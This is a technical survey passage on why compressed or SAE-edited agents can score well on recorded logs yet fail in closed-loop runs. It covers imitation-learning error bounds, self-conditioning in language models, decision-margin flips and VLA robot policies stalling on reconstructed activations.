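The horizon-independent guarantee by Foster and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, starts from the share of episodes with at least one disagreement. Write ρ for this share and R for the largest possible total reward. Then, for a deterministic expert,

$$J_R(\pi) - J_R(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; R\,\rho \;\le\; 4R\,D_H^2(P, \hat{P}), \qquad D_H^2(P,\hat{P}) = \sum_{\tau}\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{\hat{P}(\tau)}\right)^2$$

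J_R is expected total reward, and D_H² is the squared Hellinger distance between the two agents' probabilities for whole episodes τ. T does not appear in the formula. The value of ρ is the same whichever agent is acting, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. An error measured on the expert's episodes therefore applies to the imitator's without amplification.

Training can make this distance small. Suppose an imitator chooses among N policies, one of which is the expert's, by minimising the log loss on n demonstrations. The log loss is the sum of −log π̂(a | s) over the expert's actions. Foster and colleagues show that with probability 1 − δ the gap is at most

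$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}$$

With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the success rate falls by at most 8.5 percentage points, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000. This independence from task length depends on the imitator using the same policy at every step. If it had to learn a separate rule for each step, ln N would grow with T, and so would the bound.

The result is consistent with quadratic growth because the T²ε bound is for a fixed error rate per step, whereas training with log loss limits the errors in a whole episode, so the rate per step has to be lower in longer episodes. Suppose 2% of episodes contain a disagreement, and each of these contains exactly one. Then ε is 0.04% for 50 steps and 0.004% for 500. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, the T²ε bound on the loss is 1 for 50 steps and 10 for 500, the same as Rρ. The bound grows linearly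 with T because the total reward does, and it would not grow if the total reward were fixed.

The guarantee is weaker for agents that sample their actions, as language models often do. If the squared Hellinger distance is 0.01, a deterministic agent's success rate can fall by at most 4 percentage points. For an agent that samples, the leading term of the bound can reach 12 percentage points, and the bound has further terms.

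Foster and colleagues trained imitators to control a simulated two-legged walker and to play the Atari game BeamRider. With reward normalised for length, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow as the tasks got longer, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly.

The inequality with ρ still holds for an internal edit, but nothing makes the edit's error rate fall as tasks get longer. A quantized model that makes a wrong choice at 0.1% of steps will usually make at least one in a larger share of long episodes than of short ones.

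### Exponential growth with continuous actions

These bounds are of little use for continuous actions, because two agents almost never choose exactly the same action. Small differences between their actions can do far more damage than T² growth would produce.

Suppose x_t is a robot arm's deviation from its path, in centimetres, and a_t is the correction:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + a_t$$

The arm is stable, since a deviation shrinks by 10% per step even without correction. The reference agent applies a = −0.4x, which halves the deviation at each step. In the log the arm is always exactly on its path, so every recorded state x and action a is 0.

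If the edited agent applies a = 0.2x + 0.001, its error on the log is just 0.001 at each step. But in a closed-loop run its deviation follows x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + 0.001, which reaches 1.2 cm after 50 steps and 138 cm after 100. An edited agent that applies a = −0.4x + 0.001 gets the same score on the log, but its deviation in a closed-loop run never exceeds 0.002 cm. The scores match because the two agents differ only in how they react to deviations, and the log doesn't contain any.

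An imitator could avoid the risk here by making no corrections. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct problems where it cannot. The system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, yet after T steps any smooth, deterministic imitator can have an error of order 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for T = 100 and about 17,000 for T = 200. The result applies to every method that learns only from the demonstrations.

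Their simplest illustration is one-dimensional:

$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho\,x_t + a_t, \qquad x_1 = \epsilon$$

The imitator knows ρ, which is above 1, but does not know whether the sign ξ is +1 or −1. Near zero, any smooth policy is approximately linear, a = kx, so each step multiplies the size of the deviation by |ρ + k| if ξ = +1 and by |ρ − k| if ξ = −1. At least one of these factors is no smaller than ρ. With ρ = 1.1, choosing k = −1.1 removes the deviation in one step if ξ = +1, but multiplies it by 2.2 at every step if ξ = −1. This toy system is unstable on its own. The full proof needs two dimensions, so that both candidate systems are stable and the demonstrations force the imitator to act.

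More expressive policies can avoid this problem. One that alternates between −ρx and +ρx cancels the deviation within two steps, whatever the sign. One that picks between them at random has a 50% chance of cancelling it at each step. A policy with memory can use the arm's first response to determine the sign. Two common robotics techniques resemble these strategies. *Diffusion policies* draw each action from a flexible probability distribution that depends on the state, and *action chunking* has the robot carry out several actions in a row before it takes a new observation.

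Simchowitz and colleagues tested learned policies on a stable system built to be difficult. As training went on, ordinary imitation with a squared-error loss did worse in closed-loop runs, even though its error on held-out expert data fell. A diffusion policy did better, and with chunks of several actions the error did not grow exponentially. But purely random actions beat every learned policy because they did not depend on the state, so the system's own stability damped their effects.

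Ordinary imitation also avoids exponential error growth if the expert reliably corrects deviations and the recorded states are spread widely enough, for example because someone added noise while recording. In the robot-arm example, one recorded state at x = 0.5 would reveal an action error of 0.3, about 300 times the error at zero. But when the system is unstable on its own, demonstrations without that spread may not be enough to prevent the growth, whatever kind of policy is trained.

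An edited robot policy has an advantage over an imitator trained only on the log, because it inherits most of its reactions from the reference agent. These may well include the reactions that keep errors from growing, but a small action error on a log of smooth runs is not evidence that they do.

### Language models that read their own mistakes

A language model chooses each token from a fixed list, so the bounds for discrete actions apply. Its weakness is closer to the braking car's, because its mistakes stay in the transcript it uses to choose its next action.

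*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* measures this with a simple task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. At every turn it receives a word and has to add that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The researchers wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

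Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because these models learned to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors. Larger models were no less susceptible.

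Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to get answers right, or because each turn's reasoning starts afresh. For a model without such reasoning, keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped.

Whether mistakes die out depends partly on how long they stay in the context. As a rough model, suppose each mistake stays there for w steps and raises the chance of a new mistake at each of those steps by c. It then causes cw further mistakes on average, and each of those causes cw more. If cw is below 1, the chain dies out, and one mistake leads to an average total of 1/(1 − cw), including the original. If c is 5 percentage points (an invented figure) and w is 10, the total is 2. If w is 50, each mistake causes 2.5 others on average, and they multiply until nearly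 every step is wrong.

On more realistic tasks, the text of past errors alone appears to have a modest effect on agents. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports an experiment in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, in which agents resumed from the same state with the same number of actions left. Adding invalid actions and the resulting error messages to the history lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than adding neutral text of the same length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gives a much higher figure, estimating that 48% of failures in ALFWorld resemble self-conditioning. The controlled experiment deserves more weight because the 48% estimate comes from reading descriptions of failed runs, where it is hard to tell whether early mistakes caused the later ones or the task was simply hard.

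The effect is larger when a model retries a problem with its failed attempt in view. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found performance drops of 10 to 20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. Neither outside feedback nor a successful check by the model itself fully removed the effect.

### Recovery in language-model agents

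The failed runs in the previous section could not show how often agents recover. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 613 pairs of errors, each pair from a single task, to see whether recovering from one error helps with the next. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors without help. The recovery rate was 76.0% when the two errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they were of different types. An earlier error in the transcript may therefore help, if the transcript also contains the fix. Some types of error may also be easier to fix, which would explain part of the difference.

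Training can improve recovery without improving ordinary steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning on whole episodes. They put both versions in the same states and scored the next action. The tasks were programming, scored by unit tests, and FrozenLake, a grid game in which they could calculate the exact value of each move.

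| | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model chose better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after an inserted error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success from error states, before training | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success from error states, after training | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model was slightly worse on ordinary states but completed more tasks. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097. Conversely, an internal edit that damaged only the skills an agent uses after a mistake could make it complete fewer tasks while barely changing its scores on a log of mostly successful steps.

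Two agents can also differ from the start and not drift much further apart. Yi and Song (2027), in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, gave one model the same coding tasks through different harnesses, the software that passes on the model's commands and shows it the results. They asked the model to forecast up to 20 steps ahead and scored the difference between the forecasts from 0 to 1. The average was 0.41 at one step, 0.40 at five, and 0.45 at both eight and twenty.

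This is only weak evidence that differences stay level in practice. The model simulated the steps without taking them, so no mistake could change the environment. One component of the score, disagreement about the next action, was already at its maximum at the first step and could not rise. The difference in numerical forecasts grew from 0.04 to 0.13.

### Reversible actions, feedback and memory

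An agent can recover only if it can undo its mistakes and has time to do so. It can restore a file from version control, for example, but it can't take back a payment. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning's advantage shrank, and on some tasks disappeared or reversed, when they allowed fewer turns. They warn that such training may not be worthwhile when actions can't be undone, because it can make single steps worse. The same edited agent might therefore do well with 50 turns and badly with 10.

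The kind of work also matters. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for completed parts. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Errors may compound more in software, where later changes build on earlier ones. But Khanal and colleagues measured length by how long a person would take, so a longer document task may not need many more steps from an agent.

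The agent also has to notice the mistake. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models are poor at spotting errors in their own reasoning, but that on school-level maths problems they often corrected the same wrong claim when it was labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. A tool's response does not always reveal an error, however. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,074 episodes in which an agent had declared a planning task finished. In 393 of them, the plan contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set after checking only that it was saved, not that it was right.

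Deleting mistakes from an agent's memory can backfire, even though self-conditioning suggests it should help. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents after they had saved a wrong value, edited the transcript and let another model continue. The second model got 51% of the next few values right when a neutral note was added, and 66% when the note pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value. In another version, they rewrote the transcript so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value, but left the wrong one in the plan. The second model then got 44% right, compared with 50% when the transcript was unedited.

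They found the same pattern in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, by varying whether the agent received a message that a database update had worked or failed. When the update had failed, the agent completed the whole task 28% of the time after a success message and 45% after a failure message. When the update had worked, it completed the task 49% of the time after a success message and 38% after a failure message. Dropping old turns worked in the running-total task because the scoring ignored errors in the total. But when a mistake has changed a file or database, the agent needs some record of the mistake to fix it.

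## Why can an edit pass on recorded data and still miss the errors that matter?

A score on recorded data can be misleading even for a single step, before any error has had time to grow. The researcher may test the edit on the wrong states, hide important errors by averaging, or measure the wrong output.

### Substitutes fitted to recorded states

An SAE learns its features from a set of activations and reconstructs similar activations best. Tests often use similar activations too. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, evaluates its SAEs on a billion held-out tokens from the same distribution as the training data.

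Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified models on data unlike their training data. They trained small Transformers (the usual architecture for language models) on strings of nested brackets such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict closing brackets whose partners were at least ten positions back. They were perfect on new strings with familiar nesting patterns, almost perfect on unfamiliar patterns, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting than the training data.

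The researchers then simplified the second layer, which finds the most recent unmatched bracket by comparing the current position's vector with each earlier position's vector. One simplification kept only the few directions in which these vectors varied most over 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. It disagreed with the original much more often on unfamiliar patterns, even though the original was still nearly always right. Replacing each vector with the nearest of a set of typical vectors caused the same problem. The simplified vectors seem to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but lose finer detail that the model needs for unfamiliar patterns.

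Another simplification, which used no data, made the layer attend only to the highest-scoring position instead of several. This version matched the original on everything except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate, so a researcher who relied on it would have overestimated the original model. Unrepresentative fitting data therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger models that predicted the next character in Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but no less often on Java functions with deeper nesting. The gap between Java and the other languages was widest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head cut agreement on those names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Coding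 agents constantly copy file and variable names, so this weakness could do serious damage.

Ablation can look harmless for the same reason. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to classify bracket strings, using training data that two different rules fit equally well. They made every attention head weight all earlier positions equally. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. On strings that the two rules classify differently, the ablation had large effects, making some models worse and others better. The effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest the models contain backup mechanisms that make up for the loss on familiar data but are unreliable elsewhere.

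If a substitute matches the original model only on familiar inputs, researchers who find no "deception circuits" in the substitute can't conclude that the original is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, raises this issue.

Some findings do carry over to new data. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports tests on five tasks. Researchers identified the internal features that drive a model's answers on familiar data, and these were better than other features at predicting whether the model would be right on unfamiliar data.

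Measuring activation fidelity can also reveal when an SAE fits poorly. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), an SAE for an image model had an unexplained variance of 193% on a set of bird photographs, which is worse than always predicting the mean, and steering with its features lowered accuracy. A researcher could compute the same figure on the states an edited agent visits, where a sharp rise would show that the SAE no longer fits.

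Formal guarantees do not solve this problem. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derive an upper limit on a language model's average loss from measurements that include the loss when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. The limit applies only to independent samples of text from the distribution they measured, so it does not cover successive states in an agent's episode, which depend on one another. They also count the limit as informative whenever it is below the loss of uniform guessing, which is a low standard for a substitute.

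### Averages that hide decisive steps

Suppose a coding agent takes 50 actions in an episode and writes 100 tokens for each. Ninety-nine of the 100 are routine reasoning, punctuation and syntax, which the reference agent and the edited agent predict identically. The remaining token determines whether the agent restores a file or deletes it. The reference agent chooses to restore it with probability 0.7, and the edited agent with probability 0.3.

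If both agents always take the likelier option, the edited agent makes the opposite choice at all 50 deciding tokens, yet it agrees with the reference agent on 99% of tokens overall. The KL divergence is 0.34 nats at each deciding token and zero everywhere else, so it averages only 0.0034 nats per token. An edited agent that wrote "large" for "big" at 50 routine tokens but got every decision right would also have 99% agreement.

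*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* compares Qwen3-8B with a quantized version that chose the same token at 98.1% of 6,531 positions. The 124 differences were spread roughly evenly over the length of the responses, and the paper concludes that quantization errors do not compound. But the test used teacher forcing, which restores the original model's text after every difference, so it could not have detected compounding. With about eight differences per response, the quantized model would probably have diverged from the original's text in nearly every response if it had run freely.

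Disagreement is also very uneven in real models. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compares a reasoning model with a 3-bit version of itself. The two diverged most at words like "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where the model may change course, and least at mathematical and formatting tokens. The original wrote 0.57 of these hesitation tokens per mathematical token, and the 3-bit version wrote 1.15.

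The correlation between token scores and task success may also come mostly from a small share of tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites work by Fang and colleagues, who classed 9% of tokens in natural text as key. Perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) on those tokens had a correlation of about −0.96 with task performance, while perplexity on the remaining tokens had a correlation close to zero.

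An edit can therefore improve average performance while making the model worse at a specific task. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a new type of SAE for GPT-2 with a standard one. With the new type, KL divergence was 1 to 3% lower on ordinary web text, but accuracy was also 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something.

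Rarely used knowledge is easy to lose in the same way. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), rounding the activations of four models raised perplexity by 6 to 16%, while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10 to 23%. The models were six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that only one of them knew as a fact they all knew. Perplexity still usually ranked the rounding methods correctly, so it was useful for choosing between them.

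Counting changed tokens can also miss the errors that matter, because the count gives every change the same weight. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared two ways of pruning the model Gemma-3-4B. On maths problems, both had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points and the other raised it by 5.

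One remedy is to score the deciding tokens separately. In the coding example, agreement on those tokens would be 0%. Commands and file names are easy to pick out of a transcript, but it is much harder to find the earlier point in the reasoning where the agent settled on a command.

### Choices between near-equal options

A model may strongly prefer one option or barely prefer it to the next. The *decision margin* measures the difference:

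$$g = \log p(a_1) - \log p(a_2)$$

Let the margin g be the log-probability of the most likely option, a₁, minus that of the second most likely, a₂. If an edit changes the margin by Δg, the two options switch order when Δg < −g. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give a margin of 0.04 nats, which a very small disturbance can overcome. It takes a much larger one to overcome the margin of about 3.5 nats between probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03.

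Changing how a computer rounds numbers can flip near-ties between a model's first and second choices. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats. For TinyLlama, a small model, the answers to 59 of 100 school-level maths problems differed between the formats. At the steps they examined in those answers, the median margin between the top two choices was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 were exact ties. In answers that stayed the same, the median margin at matched steps was 5.9, which means the first choice was about 365 times as likely as the second.

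Other studies of rounding found the same pattern. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports 62 flips in 32,640 steps when a model processed 32 texts at once instead of one. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps with the smallest margins. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) examines rounding in a faster method of generating text and reports 296 divergences, only one of which had a margin above 0.25. An edit that disturbs the model more can also flip steps with larger margins.

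Near-ties also make a low KL divergence less reassuring than it looks. Suppose an edit shifts the score of each option by an amount of order ε. Margins shift by a similar amount, so the edit can flip only choices with margins of about ε or less. If small margins are evenly spread, the number of such choices is proportional to ε. KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing changes, so for small shifts it grows as ε². The flip rate therefore grows with the square root of KL:

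$$\text{flip rate} \approx c\,\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Felicio tested this on 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 language models. c ranged from 0.13 to 0.57, depending on the model and the text. At a mean KL of 0.01 nats, 1.3 to 5.7% of tokens therefore change, or 4 to 17 tokens in a step of 300. Reducing the KL a hundredfold reduces the number of changed tokens only about tenfold.

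Total variation distance (TV) is easier to interpret, since the flip rate was typically about 1.05 times the average TV. That ratio is an observed pattern, and the guarantee is weaker. For the top choice to change, the old favourite's loss of probability and the new one's gain must together cover the gap δ between the original top two. Neither change can exceed TV, so a flip requires a TV of at least δ/2. If the original top two have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03, that minimum is 0.46.

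A robot can also have near-ties if its policy chooses from a fixed list of movements. Suppose a policy calculates how far to move an arm and rounds the distance to the nearest centimetre. An edit that increases the calculated distance by 0.1 mm usually doesn't change the movement. But if the distances are evenly spread, the edit pushes 1% of them over a rounding boundary, and the arm then moves a full centimetre further. In general, if the policy rounds to multiples of w, a smaller shift d has a d/w chance of changing the movement, and the change is always w. The average change is still d, but coarser rounding makes changes rarer and larger. If a gripper can only open or close, any change replaces one action with the opposite one.

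Greedy decoding, in which a model always takes its most likely token, can also turn a small difference in probability into a different command. Suppose the reference agent gives two commands probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the edited agent gives them 0.49 and 0.51. If the agents sample their commands, they behave almost identically at that step, with a total variation distance of only 0.02, but if they decode greedily, they issue different commands every time.

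Many flips are harmless because either option would do. When Du and colleagues changed the number format for Qwen2.5-3B, only 26% of its programs stayed the same token for token, but 98% had the same test result. On maths problems, however, the change switched 19% of answers between right and wrong. The margin alone can't show whether a model is choosing between two synonyms or between keeping a file and deleting it.

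### Scoring the wrong output

Some models produce text and physical actions from the same internal state. The driving model Alpamayo writes a short explanation and plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. InstructVLA does something similar for a robot arm. Both contain a language model, so a researcher might check an edit with the usual text scores. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that an edit can change the actions while barely changing those scores.

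Even in an unedited model, you can tell fairly little about the action from the text. Over 1,181 driving clips, Alpamayo used only 258 different explanations. For 36.9% of the clips, another clip had the same explanation but the opposite outcome, with the car stopping in one and not in the other. The most common explanation, about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared with planned distances from 10 to 208 metres. A separate language model that read only the explanations correctly predicted whether the car would stop in 84.3% of clips, compared with 75.5% for always guessing that it would not.

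Feng and colleagues then found a direction in the internal state, d, to which the action is highly sensitive. They compared it with the directions that most affect two text measures, the probability of the original words and their lead over the next-best words. If P projects a vector onto those text directions, the overlap is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert P d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The average overlap was 1.87% in Alpamayo (compared with about 1% for a random direction) and 5.28% in InstructVLA. Removing the overlapping part left more than 99.8% of the direction's length in both models.

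Next they moved Alpamayo's internal state along the remaining, action-sensitive directions. The planned path shifted by an average of 23 cm at a teacher-forced KL of 0.0001 nats, and by 50 cm at 0.0005. At the same KL, moving the state along text-sensitive or random directions shifted the path by at most 5 mm. The contrast was much weaker in InstructVLA, where at a KL of 0.001 the action-sensitive directions moved the arm only 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as the most effective of the other directions.

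A half-metre shift could matter a great deal when a car passes a cyclist. Feng and colleagues chose directions for their effect on the action, and an ordinary edit is unlikely to follow one of them exactly. But choosing an SAE by its text scores does nothing to protect these directions.

### Ablation on a fixed record

To find out what information an agent uses, researchers often train a model to predict its recorded choices, remove or replace one of the model's inputs, and measure how much worse the predictions get. They may take a small drop in accuracy as evidence that the agent made little use of that information. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested this inference on simulated agents with known rules. In one task, an agent made 200 choices among four options whose payoffs drifted.

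Xie trained three neural networks to predict agents' choices, then gave each network one agent's past choices with another agent's rewards. For agents that relied on rewards and had no habit of repeating or avoiding their last choice, this swap raised the true rule's loss by 2.07 nats but the networks' losses by only 0.08 to 0.46 nats. The networks therefore made the rewards look much less important than they were.

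The networks could manage without correct rewards because past choices contain much of the same information. An agent that has picked one option ten times in a row has probably been doing well with it. A Llama model that never saw the rewards had a loss of 0.475 nats, compared with 0.392 for one that saw them and 1.386 for random guessing.

Models that predicted choices better did not always respond more realistically to the swap. In this task, a simple learning rule predicted choices worse than the networks did, but its predictions changed more like the true rule's. In a second task, where agents searched a grid for rewards, Llama did better than the simple rule on both measures.

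Xie's test keeps the recorded choices fixed. A live agent that received different rewards would make different choices, and those would become part of its history, so even the figure of 2.07 nats does not show what would happen to a live agent.

Removing an internal feature can look harmless for a similar reason. Suppose a robot's policy can see its own recent actions, and an edit deletes the feature indicating that the robot is holding a cup. The actions in the log are those of a robot carrying a cup, so the edited policy may correctly continue them. When it acts on its own, it might never start carrying the cup.

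### Would wider test data solve the problem?

Substitutes fitted to familiar states can pass despite these errors largely because the recorded data are too narrow. Testing them on more varied data reveals the failures, and training them on more varied data can repair some of them. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) describes adding a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) that learns to reconstruct what the first one misses in a new domain, such as Russian text or chemistry.

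Friedman and colleagues expect that including deeper strings would have made one of their simplifications more faithful, but they warn that a simplification could still drop an important feature that varies little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a fixed number of features can also miss details. According to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), it captures mainly the most common patterns in broad data and may need a narrower domain to represent the rest. Even a very varied log of the reference agent can leave out states that only the edited agent reaches.

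More data does not fix averaging, because a larger sample with the same mix of tokens only makes the same average more precise. The token that determines whether the agent deletes a file still counts for 1% of it. Data closer to the task may not be enough either. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) compared KL divergence with benchmark results for 28 quantized versions of one model and 41 of another. Over the full range, lower KL divergence went with better results (correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant.

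The link stayed weak across 14 variants of the measurement, including agreement on the top token and KL on responses to task-like prompts. The result is partly built in, because Nikolić and colleagues set the cutoff for "closest" at a point below which the correlation was not significant. Their explanation is still useful. KL mainly reflects how many answers change, while the benchmark score also depends on whether they change for the better. If V of N answers change between right and wrong, and a share f of those changes are improvements, the score changes by

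$$\frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

If 20 of 100 answers change, the score stays the same when half the changes are improvements and falls by 20 points when none are, as could happen if compression errors all push in the same direction. But when an edit is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, the number of changes also matters. Among the closest versions, KL correlated strongly with this number for one model (0.94) and moderately for the other (0.55).

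Testing on a wider range of data gives a better estimate of how often near-ties occur, but the edited agent will still flip some of them. A researcher would learn more by checking what each flip does at the steps where the agent chooses an action. If the researcher scores only the words, adding more text can't reveal a change in a car's planned path. A larger set of recorded choices also can't show how a live agent would respond to an ablation, because the recorded choices never change.

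## What happens when a robot policy runs on reconstructions of its own activations?

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually take a model already trained on images and text, attach a part that produces actions, and train the combined model on recordings of robots at work (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*). Each layer of the policy holds one activation vector per position, where a position is a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming action.

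Vision-language-action (VLA) policies are useful for testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because a simulator can run the edited policy through whole tasks and score the outcome. Most of the tests below use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites of ten. The Object suite varies what the robot picks up, Spatial varies where things are, and Goal varies what the robot must do in a single scene. LIBERO-10 mixes all three in longer tasks.

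The two policies tested most, OpenVLA and π0.5, produce actions in different ways. An action consists of seven numbers that specify how the gripper moves, turns, and opens or closes. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and picks the seven bins one after another, as a language model picks words. In π0.5, a backbone called PaliGemma reads the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, produces a chunk of 50 actions at once. The expert starts from random numbers and refines them into continuous movements over about ten passes, a method called flow matching.

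### Nearly perfect reconstructions and no completed tasks

Jin and colleagues recorded 50 runs of every LIBERO task and trained a separate SAE for each suite and layer. They then ran the policies with one layer's activations replaced by the SAE's reconstructions at every step of the episode. They ran each task ten times per layer, for a total of 400 runs per layer. The hooked success rate is the share of these runs that complete the task.

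| Where the reconstruction went | Variance explained | Success, unedited | Hooked success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (the last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

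The scores for π0.5's backbone are inflated because they include padding after the instruction and positions for a camera that the robot does not have. Without those positions, the variance explained ranged from 85.2% to 99.5%, depending on the layer. So π0.5 kept working at a layer where the SAE lost about 15% of the variance at the remaining positions, while OpenVLA failed every task at a layer where the SAE lost 0.1% of the variance.

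Jin and colleagues trained three SAEs for OpenVLA's last layer on the Goal suite, each from a different random initialization. All three explained about 99.5% of the variance, but when the policy ran on their reconstructions, its success rate averaged 32%, compared with 76% for the unedited policy on the same starting positions. Bad luck in training the SAEs therefore doesn't explain OpenVLA's failures.

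The SAE's features also lost some information about how the task was going. A simple classifier used OpenVLA's activations, averaged over a run, to predict whether the run had succeeded. On the Spatial suite, its accuracy was 98% with the original activations and 79% with the SAE's features, compared with 50% for guessing. On the Object suite, the accuracies were 94% and 93%.

A score of 99.9% may also be easier to reach than it sounds. The SAE at layer 16 used only about 1,000 of its 32,768 features, which suggests that a few directions account for most of the variance there, as the arm's position did in the earlier gripper example.

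### The stall

OpenVLA's failed runs mostly ended in the same way. The policy began to output near-zero actions and never stopped. OpenVLA sees only the current camera image and the instruction, so it has no record of what it did a moment ago. If the arm doesn't move, the next image is almost identical to the last one, and the policy calculates almost the same action again:

$$a_t \approx 0 \;\Rightarrow\; s_{t+1} \approx s_t \;\Rightarrow\; a_{t+1} \approx a_t \approx 0$$

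A single near-zero action can therefore make the whole episode fail. A policy with a memory might detect that nothing had changed for ten steps. π0.5 might start moving again instead because it begins every chunk from new random numbers, so it can produce a slightly different movement from the same image.

### Averaging over positions

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compared two ways of building an SAE for a robot policy. A per-token SAE reconstructs the vector at each position separately. A pooled SAE averages the vectors over all positions, reconstructs the average and copies the result to every position.

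The unedited π0.5 policy completed 89.9% of tasks. It completed 81.3% when it ran on per-token sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions of its action expert's activations, and 3.3% when it ran on pooled reconstructions. These are averages over 18 layers and all four suites, with 1,440 runs for each type of SAE. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reports that the pooled SAEs explained more than 95% of the variance (a normalized error below 0.05).

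That score is probably for the average vector, which is what a pooled SAE learns to reconstruct. Suppose the activations contain +1, for "lower the arm", during the first 25 actions in a chunk and −1, for "raise it", during the last 25. The average is 0, so a pooled SAE that reconstructs it perfectly puts 0 in all 50 positions, and the robot gets neither instruction. The collapse to 3.3% is therefore weak evidence that a good reconstruction can ruin an episode, because most of the vectors the robot received were not good reconstructions of its own activations.

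A second way of writing the pooled reconstruction back supports this reading. Write h_i for the activation at position i, h̄ for the average over positions and r(h̄) for its reconstruction. The first method below is plain replacement. The second, residual write-back, apparently adds only the change that the SAE made to the average:

$$h_i' = r(\bar h) \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_i' = h_i + \left(r(\bar h) - \bar h\right)$$

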